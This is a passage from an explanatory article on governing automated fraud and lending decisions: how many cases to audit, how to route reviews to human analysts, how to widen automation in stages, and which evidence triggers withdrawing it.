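Auditing more transactions can reduce the total workload. In one comparison on the online payments data, auditing 5% of transactions led to a total workload of 27.0%, because there was too little evidence to automate much. Auditing 10% reduced the workload to 23.2%, while auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. Delayed results also reduced automation. On the Bitcoin data with 20% audits, it fell from 75.3% with immediate results to 42.4% with a delay of seven periods.

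These figures come from simulations. The datasets contain no real audits or analysts' decisions, so each simulated audit returned the recorded answer, and the simulated analysts never got tired or made mistakes. If real auditors missed half of the frauds, they would report half the true rate, and the bank would automate too much. The limits apply to the number of frauds, not their value. In the card data, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments.

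A simpler policy, which set its thresholds once from early audits and kept them, automated more of the card and Bitcoin transactions than Deng's framework and needed less review. It also stayed within the average limits for approved fraud. The framework's advantage is that it gives the bank a reason, stated in advance, to believe it is still safe to let the software decide cases on its own, and a rule for returning cases to human reviewers when that reason no longer holds.

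### Sending each case to the right analyst

Related research studies who should get the cases that do need a person. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove that when each person or model can take only a fixed share of the cases, the best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy on it after subtracting a "shadow price" for their time.

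Suppose Anna decides 95% of business loans and 90% of consumer loans correctly, while Ben decides 80% and 85% correctly. The lender receives equal numbers of both, and each analyst can take half of the files. Anna is better at both, but her advantage is 15 points on business loans and only 5 on consumer loans. If the lender subtracts 10 points from each of her scores because her time is limited, she gets 85 on business loans, above Ben's 80, and 80 on consumer loans, below his 85. She therefore takes the business loans and Ben takes the consumer loans. Together they are right 90% of the time, compared with 87.5% if the lender assigns files at random.

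Fraud teams rarely know their analysts' accuracy this well. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate it from past decisions, even if only one analyst saw each case. Software then assigns a whole batch of fraud alerts at once, keeping within each analyst's daily limit and taking into account that a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm. This reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average, but in one of six scenarios it was no better than random assignment. The test also used synthetic bank account applications and nine synthetic analysts.

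Matching cases to reviewers' skills can also make it harder to compare their performance. If the best reviewer gets the hardest cases, her error rate may be higher than a mediocre colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every reviewer some randomly selected cases and comparing reviewers on those.

Neither approach models what happens while cases wait. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the software sends a case to an expert only if the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of the review, including the delay to later cases. As the queue gets longer, a case has to be riskier to be sent for review.

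Saketos and colleagues also describe a problem that any lender could face. The software gets feedback on its accuracy only when an expert reviews a case. If the first five reviews of a certain type of loan find no errors, the software may estimate its accuracy on these loans as perfect and stop sending them for review. It then never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. They solve this by having the software use the lowest plausible accuracy until it has enough reviews.

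Their solution works if the software's accuracy stays constant, as their model assumes, and if experts are always right. A lender whose software may change in accuracy needs something more like Deng's audits, which continue in the automated regions for as long as the software runs. The lender can combine the two approaches by using random audits to determine which cases the software may keep, then using assignment rules to distribute the rest among the analysts.

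### Rules for widening automation

A lender that wants its software to decide more cases alone should add one defined group at a time, such as repeat loans under €2,000 to existing customers. Lonkar recommends starting in shadow mode, where the software's decisions have no effect and people continue to decide. The software then makes recommendations that people check. After that, it may decide a narrow set of low-risk cases alone, and only later the whole group.

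Before the shadow period starts, the lender should write down what result would justify the next step. The result should be an upper limit on the error rate, plus an allowance for the age of the evidence. Suppose the lender accepts an error rate of up to 2%, re-performs 400 decisions and finds 3 errors. The one-sided 95% limit is about 1.9%, which passes. If the results are two months old and the rate could have risen by 0.1 percentage points a month, the total is 2.1% and the group has to wait.

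The lender should also compare the software's error rate with the error rate after human review. Suppose the software gets 4% of decisions wrong in one group. If reviewers catch half of those errors but wrongly change 3% of the correct decisions, 4.9% end up wrong, so review isn't a safeguard for that group. Even then, the lender can't automate those decisions if the law requires a person to make them, and giving the reviewers more information may work better than removing them.

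### Rules for withdrawing it

The lender can take its time expanding automation but may have to withdraw it within hours, so it should decide beforehand what evidence would justify withdrawal and who can order it.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| An audit of 400 unflagged decisions finds 8 or more errors | Go back to the last version of the software that passed |
| Two errors have the same cause | Send the affected group to reviewers until the fault is corrected |
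| A single error is disastrous | Stop that type of decision at once and investigate |
| The model, a prompt, a data source or a threshold changes | Treat the result as a new version and test it again |
| The applicants or their data suddenly look different | Draw an extra audit sample before deciding |
| The reviewers' catch rate on planted cases falls sharply | Have others redo a sample of their recent decisions, and widen nothing |

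The limit of 8 errors is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and noticing a rise in errors quickly. If the true error rate stays at 0.84%, an audit has about a 2% chance of reaching the limit by chance. If the rate jumps to 3%, the probability is about 91%. But if the rate doubles, it is about 36%, so the lender would probably need several months to notice. With a limit of 5, the lender would notice sooner but would get a false alarm in roughly one month out of four.

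A change in the applicants calls for an audit instead of an immediate withdrawal because, as Lonkar notes, it doesn't show that accuracy has fallen. The new applicants may be easy to assess.

The ICO suggests that firms conduct manual reviews when automated decisions fall below an acceptable level, and that they agree on how long this fallback should last while developers fix the system. Manual review works well for a small group. Reading the 800 weekly-paid applications a month that the faulty income rule wrongly treats as too indebted would take 80 hours. Reading all 95,000 unflagged decisions would take 9,500 hours, so the lender needs another fallback for faults that could affect any of them, such as the previous version of the software, a lower loan limit or a temporary stop to new lending. It should test that fallback in advance, because an old version that nobody has run for a year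 may no longer work.
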